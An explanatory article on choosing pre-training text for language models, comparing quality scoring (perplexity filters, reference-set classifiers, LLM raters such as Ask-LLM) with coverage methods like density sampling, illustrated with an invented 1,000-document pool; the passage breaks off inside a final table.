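# Quality and coverage in selecting pre-training data for language models

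## What it means to select training text for quality or for coverage

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, the model repeatedly makes these predictions on a very large body of text, while an optimisation algorithm adjusts its parameters (the network's internal numbers) to improve the predictions. Most of the text comes from the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers start from, holds around 250 billion pages.

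Developers collect a pool of text and train on only part of it. Data selection is the process of choosing that part. In the scheme of Albalak and colleagues, every selection method combines a utility function, which gives each document a number, with a selection mechanism, which uses the numbers to decide whether to keep, drop or repeat each document. Methods differ most in what the number measures. Some developers want the best documents in the pool, while others want a smaller set that still contains some of every kind of text in the pool.

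### Why developers train on part of the pool

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the model's size and the amount of computation determine the number of training tokens, called the token budget. Reflection AI had a budget of 23.8 trillion tokens for its open-weight model Beam, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company began with 245 billion raw web pages, and deleting exact duplicates left 97 billion. The final mixture, which also included code and scientific documents, held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. Training therefore used each token 1.73 times on average, but code 2.32 times and multilingual web text only 0.71 times.

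The selection ratio is the share of the pool that a developer keeps, and it can be tiny. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered web dataset, keeps some 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1% of the Common Crawl text it was drawn from.

Even a developer with computing to spare would get less and less from each extra token. Researchers follow a model's progress through its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For each token in a document, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

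L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss L, or exp(L). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a loss of ln 20, about 3.0, and a perplexity of 20, the same as a uniform guess among twenty tokens.

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The usual formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, has three terms, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*:

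L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for any model, because language is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited data. Doubling D divides the last term by 2^β, however large D already is, and leaves the other two terms unchanged. Each doubling therefore reduces the loss by less than the one before, while requiring twice as many new tokens. That is a good reason to consider which tokens to train on as well as how many.

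Another problem with very strict selection is that it may leave fewer tokens than the training budget, so the model must read the same text several times. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) kept between 10% and 80% of C4, a cleaned web dataset of 184 billion tokens, but trained every model on 524 billion tokens. That is just under three passes, or epochs, over the full dataset and about 28 over a 10% selection.

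A few repeats do little harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated runs with runs on fresh text and found that a token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. By about four or five epochs, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average, though models with a much larger training budget per parameter did not reach that point until about ten. Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty to the scaling law. Its simplest form is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R the number of extra epochs, N the size of the model and U the number of distinct tokens. The penalty grows when the model gets bigger or the selected set gets smaller, and past some point another epoch raises the loss. Both groups used models of at most 2.2 billion parameters, so their exact thresholds may not carry over to models the size of Beam.

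*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, by Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), a study of models that learn from images paired with text, illustrates the developer's choice. If web data is sorted into buckets by quality and there is enough computing power to train on six buckets' worth, the developer can use the best bucket six times or the best three buckets twice each. The best bucket has higher-quality data, but the model learns less from it with each repetition.

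### Four words that are easy to confuse

Quality is a judgement of how useful a document is for training. Albalak and colleagues write that "high-quality" is not a well-defined term for pre-training data, and they use it to mean text that people wrote and probably edited, such as books and encyclopaedia entries. The judgement also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and searched for the mixture that would most help on each of two standard tests. For MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the resulting mixture had far more science and technology. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it had more pages on hobbies and fashion, and many more tutorials.

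Difficulty is how hard a document is for a model to predict, and it is usually measured by perplexity. It depends on the model as well as the document, so different models give the same document different scores. Many developers use perplexity as a quality score and keep the text that is easy for a model to predict. Sachdeva and colleagues describe it as a "difficulty" or "quality" score. But perplexity can be a poor guide to quality. A page that repeats one phrase forty times is very easy to predict but useless, and a well-written page on an obscure subject may be hard to predict but valuable. The word "difficulty" is also used in another sense. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rates documents on "comprehension difficulty", meaning conceptual complexity, and treats a high rating as good. It keeps this rating separate from those for language, knowledge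 and information.

To select for coverage and diversity, researchers need to compare documents with one another. They usually run each document through a model that returns an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the document as a point in space, close to documents with similar content. The density around a document is roughly the number of neighbours it has. Sachdeva and colleagues compute the density around a document y by summing a similarity function k(x, y) over every document x in the dataset. The function is large when x is close to y and shrinks with distance. Density is very high around a shop page built from the same template as a million others, and probably lower around a transcribed ship's log.

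Coverage is how fully the selected set represents the kinds of text in the pool, while diversity is how different the selected documents are from one another. People often use the words interchangeably, but a selection can have one without the other. A recipe, a court ruling, an annotated chess game and a Python script are very diverse but cover almost none of the web. A large random sample of the web covers it well but still contains thousands of near-copies.

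### Scoring a document and scoring a set

Quality belongs to single documents. The quality of a set U of S documents is just the average of their scores, in the notation of Fan, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*:

quality(U) = (1/S) × Σ Q(x), over the documents x in U

Each document adds the same amount to that sum regardless of which other documents are in the set. A developer can therefore get the highest average by sorting the pool by score and taking documents from the top until the budget runs out.

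Diversity does not work like that. One common measure is the average similarity between every pair of selected documents, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

diversity(U) = −(1/2S²) × Σ Σ K(x, y), over all pairs x, y in U

Here K is the similarity of two embeddings. What a document adds now depends on what the developer has already chosen. The same is true of coverage in its standard form, facility location, which finds the most similar selected document for each document in the pool and averages those similarities. For example, adding a second copy of an excellent article counts in full towards quality but adds nothing to coverage, because every document in the pool could already be matched to the first copy. The second copy also makes the set less diverse.

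*Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes diversity as a property of a whole set of documents. Exact optimisation is intractable because the number of possible subsets grows too quickly, and even approximate methods can be slow. Fan and colleagues timed a greedy algorithm, which builds the set one document at a time, on a diversity measure. It took up to 78 hours to pick 10% of 100,000 documents, whereas sorting 100,000 scores takes a fraction of a second.

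Density is hard to classify as a measure of either quality or coverage. Each document gets a single number that a developer can store and sort by, but computing it requires the whole pool. Density helps with coverage only when a sampler uses it to thin out crowded regions, as Density sampling does.

### Why a fixed budget sets the two against each other

In the caption to a chart of existing samplers, Sachdeva and colleagues write that there is "no inherent tradeoff between coverage and quality". This is right as a claim about the two concepts, because neither definition rules out a set that is both excellent and broad. A pool with plenty of good text of every kind would contain many such sets.

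The trouble starts with the budget. Divide the pool into kinds of text, and let p(g) be the share of the pool that belongs to kind g. Suppose a selection keeps a fraction s(g) of that kind. The overall selection ratio r is the sum of p(g) × s(g) over all kinds, and the share of kind g in the selected set is

q(g) = p(g) × s(g) / r

Selection leaves the mixture unchanged only if s(g) equals r for every kind of text, meaning that it keeps the same fraction of forum posts as of news stories and code. A quality cut-off does this only when scores have the same distribution within each kind. If scores correlate at all with topic or style, the cut-off changes the mixture, even if no one intended it. If all the text is kept, every fraction is 1, and selecting for quality and selecting for coverage give the same result.

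A smaller budget also magnifies the effect of a small bias in the scorer. Suppose two equally common kinds of text have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with one curve centred half a standard deviation higher. A cut-off that keeps about 60% of the pool admits 69% of the favoured kind and 50% of the other, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. With the same scorer, a cut-off that keeps only 4.5% of the pool raises the ratio to nearly 3 to 1.

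Filters used in practice change the mixture substantially. Reflection AI ran a standard set of rules for discarding bad web pages, based on surface features of the text, over the mathematical, programming and scientific web text it had already chosen for Beam. At their usual settings, the rules would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in each group. The rules are written for ordinary prose, so they tend to reject equations and code, even though nobody designed them to remove mathematics.

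Wettig and colleagues measured how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from changing the mixture of topics and formats. They drew documents at random in the topic and format proportions that the filter produced. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value, raised average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. The copied mixture reached 53.8%, which they calculated as 84% of the gain. For DCLM-fasttext, which looks for resemblance to a trusted reference set, the copied mixture recovered only 35%. A quality filter can therefore help mostly by favoring certain topics and formats, or mostly by picking better documents within them.

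Fan and colleagues reported a "significant conflict" between quality and diversity when selecting text from FineWeb, a large web dataset. Selecting for quality alone gave them tightly clustered, repetitive text, and selecting for diversity alone sharply lowered average quality. In another study, He and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens each, drawn from the top 100 billion tokens by score or from wider bands of up to 900 billion. The models trained on the top 100 billion did worst, and the documents in that band were more alike than those in the wider bands. Repeated passes over the same data cannot be the cause, since even the smallest band had enough text to train a model without reusing any. He and colleagues attribute the result to lost diversity, which is plausible, but a scorer that goes wrong at the very top of its range would produce the same result.

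The conflict between quality and coverage may fade with enough computing. Mohri and colleagues took a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and compared it with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. With little computing, models trained on the unfiltered text performed worst. Once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, the unfiltered text gave better results than all five filtered versions. For a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they project that unfiltered text would overtake one standard filter at around 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pre-training runs. Below that level, they still expect filtering to matter.

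Quality and coverage can agree under a tight budget too, when the text that scores badly is also over-represented. Deleting near-identical shop pages raises average quality and evens out the mixture. An experiment by Lee and colleagues gives a sense of how much the two agree in practice. They selected subsets of the same size for quality only, for diversity only and for both. On the web dataset DCLM, the joint selection shared 68.8% of its documents with the quality-only set and 64.8% with the diversity-only set, so at least a third of its documents were in all three subsets. On FineWeb the overlaps were 87.0% and 70.0%, so at least 57% were in all three.

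Selecting for quality and selecting for coverage differ most clearly on garbled pages. A page of broken characters resembles nothing else in the pool, so it ranks high on a measure that rewards difference and low on any sensible quality score. Full coverage of a web crawl would include such pages, which few developers want.

### An invented corpus

A made-up pool of 1,000 documents can illustrate these ideas with numbers. The documents are all the same length, so a budget in documents is also a budget in tokens.

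| Kind of document | Number in the pool | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Shop and boilerplate pages | 500 | Near-copies of one another |
| Forum posts | 250 | Informal, uneven, on many subjects |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 100 | Edited prose |
| Code or technical pages | 100 | Useful, but unlike ordinary prose |
| Garbled pages | 50 | Broken text, unlike anything else |

The developer can keep 400 of them.

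## Scoring documents for difficulty and quality

To pick the best 400 of those 1,000 documents, the developer must first score each one. The developer can measure how well a language model predicts the text, train a classifier to recognize text that resembles a trusted collection, or ask a language model whether the document is worth training on. These methods require very different amounts of compute, and they often give high scores to different pages.

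### Perplexity under a scoring model

Perplexity filtering needs a scoring model, which is usually not the model the developer wants to train. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built a perplexity filtering pipeline for Common Crawl. It first deletes repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text, and sorts the pages by language. For each of 48 languages, they then trained a 5-gram model on Wikipedia. A 5-gram model is far simpler than a neural network and predicts each token from the four before it, using counts of how often token sequences occur in its training text.

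They ran the model over every page and calculated its perplexity. A low value means the page resembles Wikipedia. They then split each language's pages into three equal parts, called the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail. Each language has its own cut-offs, because a model trained on the small Gujarati Wikipedia produces a different spread of perplexities from one trained on the English Wikipedia.

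The ranking was useful but rough. Journalism and other well-written text got low perplexities, while pages of keyword lists got high ones. But the high-perplexity tail also held good text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and forums full of specialist jargon, so Wenzek and colleagues deleted nothing on the basis of the score. The later CC-100 dataset used the same pipeline but kept only low-perplexity text, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024).

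To check the score, Wenzek and colleagues trained word embeddings, which are vectors for single words, separately on each third of the English text and tested them on analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?" Accuracy was 77.9% for embeddings trained on the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail.

After ranking text by perplexity, one must still choose which part of the ranking to train on. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested this choice on 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl, already filtered by rules to remove repetitive and toxic pages. They cut the text into pieces of 2,048 tokens and scored each piece with a neural language model. Then they trained new models of 124 million parameters on the pieces with the lowest perplexities, the highest, or those around the median, keeping between 10% and 70% of the text. Each new model trained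 on 33 billion tokens in total, so the smallest selections were repeated about 43 times.

Training on the text with the lowest perplexity gave the worst models, and training on the middle of the range gave the best. Keeping the middle 50%, as ranked by a scoring model with 52 billion parameters, worked best and lowered the trained model's perplexity on held-out text by 0.97% compared with training on everything. Keeping the middle 30% did nearly as well. The choice of scoring model also mattered. The best result with the 52-billion-parameter scorer was 2.2% better than the best with a 124-million-parameter one, and a small scorer trained on Wikipedia beat a small scorer trained on Common Crawl by 0.69%. Marion and colleagues also tried two more elaborate scores, one based on a model's prediction errors early in training and one on how much of a text a model could reproduce word for word,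 but neither did much better than random selection.

These gains are small, and the test probably favours models trained on pages of middling difficulty over those trained only on the easiest or hardest, because the held-out text came from the same crawl as the training text. In a second experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models, perplexity selection still beat random selection at every size. But random selection sometimes beat the full dataset too, so a gain of about 1% looks less impressive.

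### Easy text or hard text

Web filters usually discard surprising text because much of it is noise. There is also a reasonable case for discarding unsurprising text, since a model learns by correcting its predictions and has little to correct on a page it already predicts well. *SynthCoder* (2025), a project to train a code-completion model, drops both the 5% of training examples with the lowest perplexity, on the ground that the model has already mastered them, and the 5% with the highest, because more of them contain errors.

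That was post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a finished base model. The base model itself did the scoring, so an easy example was one it had already learned. In pre-training, text that is easy for the scoring model may still be new to the model being trained, which starts out untrained.

The best-known argument for hard examples comes from research on images. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed a perceptron, a very simple classifier that checks on which side of a boundary an input falls. A "teacher" perceptron with weights T labels each of P random inputs x:

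y = sign(T · x)

A "student" with N weights has to learn the teacher's boundary from these examples. To find out which examples are hard, they train a first student for a short time, call its weights J, and calculate a margin for each example:

m = J · (y x)

An example with a large margin is easy because it lies far from the boundary on the correct side, while one with a small margin is hard because it lies close to the boundary. A fraction f of the examples is then kept, and a new student is trained on those alone.

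Which examples to keep depended on P/N, the number of examples available for each weight. When the ratio was small, keeping the hardest examples gave worse results than random selection, and it was better to keep the easy ones. When it was large, keeping the hardest examples beat random selection by a wide margin. Sorscher and colleagues' explanation is that easy examples show roughly where the boundary runs, which a student with little data still has to learn. A student with plenty of data gets the rough position right anyway, and only examples near the boundary can refine it. They found the same switch when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs.

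The student's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples when they are selected at random, but at first falls exponentially when hard examples are selected. If the share pruned stays fixed, the error eventually returns to the slower rate, so a developer has to prune a larger share as the pool grows to keep the advantage.

Developers who train on web text have far more of it than they can use, and the theory favours hard examples when data is abundant. But the teacher in the theory never makes a mistake, so every hard example is correct and informative. Hard web text includes the keyword lists in CCNet's tail, from which a model can learn very little. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that pruning by score generally does badly once a developer keeps 30% of the data or less, and that it cannot beat the usual scaling law. Sachdeva and colleagues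 describe Ayed and Hayou's proof more narrowly, as showing that on some problems no score can beat random sampling.

Results on web text also conflict. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) kept the text with the lowest perplexities, the choice that did worst for Marion and colleagues, and got better models than without the filter. One possible reason is that their scoring model was trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers, so the text it scored as easy resembled edited prose rather than an average web page. Another is that they tested their models on questions and other tasks, whereas Marion and colleagues mainly tested how well theirs predicted more web text. The second reason looks more important, because the Wikipedia-trained scorer that Marion and colleagues tried also worked best when they kept text from the middle of the range.

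### Classifiers and reference sets

A developer can also collect examples of good text and train a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. According to Penedo and colleagues, its examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

The filter that Li and colleagues developed is now the standard example. It uses fastText, a small and very fast program that represents a document by averaging vectors for its words and for pairs of neighbouring words. They gathered about 400,000 documents, half of them the reference set and half a random sample of web pages that had been through only rule-based cleaning, and trained the classifier to predict which half a document came from. They then ran it on every document in the pool and kept the 10% with the highest probability of coming from the reference set. This probability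 in effect compares how common such text is in the reference set with how common it is on the web.

The DCLM benchmark uses the same training recipe and tests for every candidate dataset, so differences between models come from the data. The main measure is average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The table gives results for models with 6.9 billion parameters when only the reference set changed.

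| Reference set | Score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus popular explanations from Reddit | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, linked web pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Linked web pages | 34.7 |

The Reddit explanations came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people explain things in simple language. They are not an obvious standard of quality, but using them as the reference set beat using Wikipedia by more than five points. A poor reference set may even be worse than none. RefinedWeb, which was cleaned with rules and no classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, higher than the Wikipedia result, though the comparison is not exact because it is a separate dataset. Li and colleagues also found that people's own judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training data. Stricter filtering helped, at least with the best reference set,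 where keeping 20% of the documents instead of 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

FineWeb-Edu replaces the reference set with scores from a language model. Penedo and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt told the model to add up points criterion by criterion, and emphasized school-level knowledge so that highly technical pages such as research abstracts would not score too high. They then fitted a linear regression on 410,000 of the pages to predict a page's score from its embedding. The regression could score all of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 GPU-hours. They kept every document whose predicted score rounded to 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

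On the 50,000 pages held back from the fitting, the regression reached an F1 score of 82% at separating pages above and below the cut-off. F1 combines the share of selected pages that belong in the selection with the share of all pages belonging there that the regression finds. Penedo and colleagues treated Llama's marks as the truth, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama. Evidence on the quality of those marks comes from training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 37% on MMLU after training on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 33% after training on FineWeb, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 as a compromise between performance on tests like these and on others such as HellaSwag.

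Classifiers often disagree about which pages are best. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier and a DCLM-style classifier on one Common Crawl snapshot and listed the 1,000 websites that supplied the most high-quality documents according to each. Only 368 websites were on both lists. The paper concludes that developers should combine several classifiers, since each finds good documents that another misses. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines two fastText classifiers, the original DCLM one and a second whose positive examples are synthetic text and pages that a language model rated as educational.

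### Asking a language model directly

Ask-LLM, the method of Sachdeva and colleagues, needs no reference set or training run. It uses an instruction-tuned model, which has had extra training in following instructions. The prompt contains the document between two markers, followed by a question about whether the text would "contain informative signal for pre-training a large-language model". The prompt also includes a description of an informative document, which is well formatted, has some usable knowledge of the world and contains nothing harmful, racist or sexist, and then two options, yes and no.

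The method does not use the model's answer as such. A language model gives every possible next token v a number z(v), and converts these numbers into probabilities. The quality score is the probability of the token "yes":

score = exp(z(yes)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over all tokens v

The probability ranks the documents, so the developer can keep the top k for any budget k, whereas a plain yes or no would only split the pool in two. Scoring each document takes one pass through the model, with no parameter updates, and the developer can spread the work over many small machines. This still takes much more compute than fastText, and FineWeb-Edu uses a regression largely to avoid that.

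In the DCLM benchmark, the methods that needed more computation did not score higher. Li and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on text selected by each of these methods. On the 22 tasks, Ask-LLM scored 28.6, perplexity filtering 29.0 and the fastText classifier 30.2, compared with 27.5 when none of them was used. The differences are only a point or so, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly examine how much results vary from run to run.

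Sachdeva and colleagues designed Ask-LLM to fix some common mistakes of perplexity filters. These filters keep repetitive text and reject informative pages on niche subjects. They also keep questions without answers, which consist of common words in a common order but give a model nothing to learn.

An appendix to the paper has example pages, each with its percentile among all the documents in C4, where 100 is the best. The table shows some of them, with Ask-LLM scores from the smallest and largest of five scoring models and perplexity scores from the largest.

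| Page | Ask-LLM, smallest | Ask-LLM, largest | Perplexity, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber's advertisement that repeats "Plumber Leopold" | 86 | 20 | 95 |
| A string of pleading questions, like a song lyric | 2 | 5 | 97 |
| Error log from a game server, with near-identical lines | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Description of a networking device for the Amiga computer | 1 | 98 | 3 |
| Notice of a photo exhibition about a river in Chennai | 21 | 84 | 2 |
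| Report on giant lamps as public art in Manchester | 8 | 97 | 50 |
| The same journal citation printed three times | 87 | 100 | 97 |

The Amiga page and the photo exhibition are the clearest examples of pages that a strict perplexity filter would throw out even though they contain specific facts that are rare elsewhere. The evidence on repetition is more mixed. The plumber's advertisement scores very well on perplexity, but the largest scoring model puts the error log, which is also repetitive, in the bottom fifth, while the smallest puts it at 59. The paper uses the Manchester lamps as an example of a niche page that perplexity rejects, but the largest model ranks them in the middle.

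Ask-LLM makes mistakes too. Its smallest model gave the plumber a high score and the Amiga page a very low one, so the method depends heavily on a capable scorer. Even the largest model ranked a page consisting of one citation in three formats among the best documents in C4, perhaps because citations look scholarly and the prompt's criteria include knowledge and formatting. Sachdeva and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often. More broadly, they found almost no correlation between the rankings from Ask-LLM and perplexity across 500,000 random documents.

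Developers usually deal with the repetition problem separately, with a rule that discards repetitive pages before any model scores them. Mohri and colleagues trace one such rule back to the training data for Gopher, an early large model from DeepMind. Perplexity filtering also takes a lot of computation. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the scoring model with a count of how often each token occurs in the whole collection. It filters documents by the average of these frequencies and by how widely they vary within the document. This took less than a thousandth of the time of perplexity filtering and had the best average result on 20 tests. If token counts can match a neural scoring model, much of what perplexity filtering achieves may come from removing obvious noise.

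### Perplexity and influence on performance

Perplexity and ratings are both stand-ins for what a developer actually wants to know, which is whether training on a document will make the model better. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, measured that more directly for computer code. They trained a model with about one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code, and then took 20,000 new code samples in ten programming languages. For each sample x, they calculated an influence score:

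I(x) = L(V | M) − L(V | M′)

M is the model and M′ is the same model after one training step on x. L is the loss on V, a set of programming problems with solutions. A positive score means the step on x made the model better at the problems.

They sorted the samples into bands by perplexity and averaged the influence scores in each band. The averages hardly differed, and most lay between −0.0004 and 0, while the scores of individual samples often varied by more than that. On most of the tasks, samples with low or high perplexity had slightly better scores than those in between, contrary to the idea that medium perplexity is best. On one set of Python problems, influence rose steadily with perplexity, so the harder code was more useful.

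A language-model rater did no better. Xing and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the samples' educational value from 1 to 5, as FineWeb-Edu's makers did with web pages. About 90% of the samples got a 1 or a 2, and average influence fell slightly as the rating rose from 1 to 4.

The influence score seems to measure something real. When Xing and colleagues continued training on the higher-scoring half of the samples, the model usually did better than with the other half. But the score depends heavily on the stage of training and the task. Sample rankings at 20 billion and 100 billion training tokens had a correlation of only 0.26, and rankings for some pairs of tasks were negatively correlated. Any fixed score will struggle to predict something that varies this much. Xing and colleagues did not train models on perplexity-selected code, so they have not shown that such filtering is useless, and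 a single training step is a narrow test. Still, their result weighs against using perplexity to pick the most valuable samples from code that is already reasonably clean.

### Two quality selections from the invented corpus

Selecting by perplexity or by a rater's scores can yield very different documents from the invented pool of 1,000. In this example, the perplexities come from a model trained on encyclopaedia text, and the ratings come from a language model prompted with a question like Ask-LLM's. For simplicity, each method gives all documents of the same kind the same score.

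| Kind of document | In the pool | Perplexity | Kept by lowest perplexity | Rating | Kept by highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Shop and boilerplate pages | 500 | 30 | 300 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Forum posts | 250 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Code or technical pages | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.7 | 100 |
| Garbled pages | 50 | 400 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The 400 documents with the lowest perplexity consist of all 100 encyclopaedia articles and 300 of the shop pages. Standard sales phrases are easy to predict, so they score nearly as well as edited prose. The filter removes the garbled pages, but also all the code and forum posts. By the rater's scores, the selection is slightly worse than a random draw, with an average rating of 0.375 compared with 0.386 for the whole pool.

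Taking the middle of the range, as Marion and colleagues recommend, does not help here. If the developer ranks the documents by perplexity and keeps numbers 301 to 700, the selection contains 300 shop pages, 100 forum posts and no encyclopaedia articles. Marion and colleagues removed repetitive pages before they started, but this pool still has 500 near-copies in the middle of the ranking.

The rater's selection has an average rating of 0.65. It keeps all the encyclopaedia articles and code, and fills the remaining 200 places with forum posts, chosen at random because they all have the same rating. It contains no shop pages, although they make up half the pool. A developer may be glad to lose most of them, but a model that never trains on a product description could be poor at writing one.

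The near-copies were left out only because the rater gave them low ratings. If the shop pages had been well written and the rater had given them 0.95, the 400 top-rated documents would all have been near-copies of the same page.

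## Scoring documents for coverage

Under the quality measures described so far, a page gets the same score whether the pool holds one copy of it or five hundred. A coverage score has to depend on the rest of the pool. The main example for pre-training text is Density sampling, which Sachdeva and colleagues introduced alongside Ask-LLM. It scores each document by how crowded its region of embedding space is, then keeps a smaller share of the documents from crowded regions.

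### The kernel sum

Density sampling starts with an embedding of every document. Sachdeva and colleagues used Sentence-T5-Base, a small model that turns a text into 768 numbers. The score of a document y is the density described earlier, known as a kernel sum:

score(y) = Σ k(x, y), over every document x in the pool

The similarity function k is called the kernel, and a setting called the bandwidth controls how fast k falls as the distance between two documents grows. As the bandwidth widens, the documents that count as neighbours go from only near-copies to much of the pool.

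In the invented pool, suppose k is 1 for two documents of the same kind and 0 for any other pair. Every shop page then scores 500, every forum post 250, every encyclopaedia article and code page 100, and every garbled page 50.

The method's performance depends on the embeddings. Sachdeva and colleagues adapted it from a sampler for genome data that compared sequences by the short fragments they share. When they compared text in the same way, the method did no better than random selection.

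### Estimating density with a table of counts

C4 has 364 million documents, so computing every kernel sum directly would take about 1.3 × 10^17 comparisons. Density sampling instead estimates the sums with locality-sensitive hash functions. Each function assigns every embedding to one of a fixed number of buckets, usually putting close embeddings in the same bucket and distant ones in different buckets. The type used here, roughly, projects each embedding onto a random line, divides the line into equal intervals and returns the number of the interval where the embedding lands.

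Now let k(x, y) be the probability that such a function h puts x and y in the same bucket. The expected number of documents in y's bucket is then exactly the kernel sum:

expected count = Σ Pr[h(x) = h(y)] = Σ k(x, y)

One hash function gives a very noisy estimate, so the method uses R = 1,000 of them, each with its own row of 20,000 counters. On the first pass through the pool, the program finds each document's bucket in every row and adds 1 to that bucket's counter. On the second pass, it looks up each document's 1,000 counters again and averages them to get the document's density score.

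Researchers call such a table of counts a sketch. This one has 20 million four-byte counters, which take up 80 MB however large the pool is. The two passes need about 7 × 10^11 hash evaluations instead of 10^17 comparisons. The embeddings would take up about another 1.1 terabytes at four bytes per number, and producing them takes further computation. Other coverage methods need embeddings too, and many also have to cluster the documents, which Density sampling avoids.

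### Drawing in inverse proportion to density

The program then draws documents without replacement, with probability proportional to 1/score, a method called inverse propensity sampling. Sachdeva and colleagues also tried keeping only the documents with the highest or lowest density, but both methods lost coverage and performed poorly.

The pseudocode in the February 2024 version of the paper by Sachdeva and colleagues has an error in its last line, which gives the probability as S/ΣS, where S is the density score. That would favour crowded regions, the opposite of what the text and the theorem require. In the invented pool, the first draw would be a shop page three times out of four. The version published at ICLR in 2026 appears to correct the fraction to ΣS/S. This is proportional to 1/S, but it is larger than 1, so it needs rescaling to be a probability.

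The theorem behind the method concerns a pool of N documents drawn independently from a distribution with density P over embedding space. If the sampler keeps each document x with probability proportional to 1/S(x), the distribution Q of the documents it keeps tends to the uniform distribution. The proof is short:

- As the number of hash functions R grows, S(x) converges to the average of k(x_i, x) over the pool, with an error that shrinks like √(log R / R).
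- As the pool grows, that average converges to P(x). Sachdeva and colleagues cite a standard result on kernel density estimates here, which needs the kernel to be positive definite and either integrable or confined to a bounded region.
- So 1/S(x) converges to c/P(x) for some constant c, wherever P(x) is not zero.

Multiplying the chance of drawing x from P by the chance of keeping it gives

Q(x) = P(x) × c/P(x) = c

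which is the same everywhere.

The second step also requires the bandwidth to shrink as the pool grows, because with a fixed bandwidth the average converges to a blurred version of P. The bandwidth must shrink slowly enough that each document still has many neighbours. In 768 dimensions, that would take far more documents than any crawl contains, unless the embeddings occupy many fewer dimensions.

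An exactly uniform sample also has to be small. No document can have more than a 100% chance of selection, so c cannot exceed the density of the least dense region. The invented pool has only 50 garbled pages, so a sample with equal numbers of each kind could have at most 250 documents. Sachdeva and colleagues drew samples of up to 80% of C4, and a sample that large has to be similar to the pool.

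The scores may also have been too similar for the weighting to have much effect. The axis of Sachdeva and colleagues' chart of density scores runs from about 150 million to 175 million, so the weights 1/S differ by less than a fifth, compared with a factor of ten in the invented pool. If the charted values are raw counts, a typical document shares a bucket with more than 40% of C4, so sharing a bucket is a very loose definition of a neighbour.

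Drawing with such similar weights is close to random sampling, and two other results are consistent with this. Sachdeva and colleagues sorted 500,000 documents into nine topics and found that the density score favoured none of them. They attribute this to the method's focus on coverage, but a nearly constant score would give the same result. When they trained models with 800 million parameters on 10% of C4, density sampling did better than random selection on four of the eight groups of tests and worse on the other four.

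### The coverage selection from the invented corpus

Suppose the method works as intended on the invented pool, and each kind of document fills an equal volume of embedding space. Each of the 500 shop pages then has a weight of 1/500, so their total weight is 1. Every other kind also has a total weight of 1, so the ideal share is 80 documents each. The pool has only 50 garbled pages, so the selection takes all of them and divides the remaining 350 places among the other four kinds.

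| Kind of document | In the pool | Ideal share | Selected | Share of the pool | Share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
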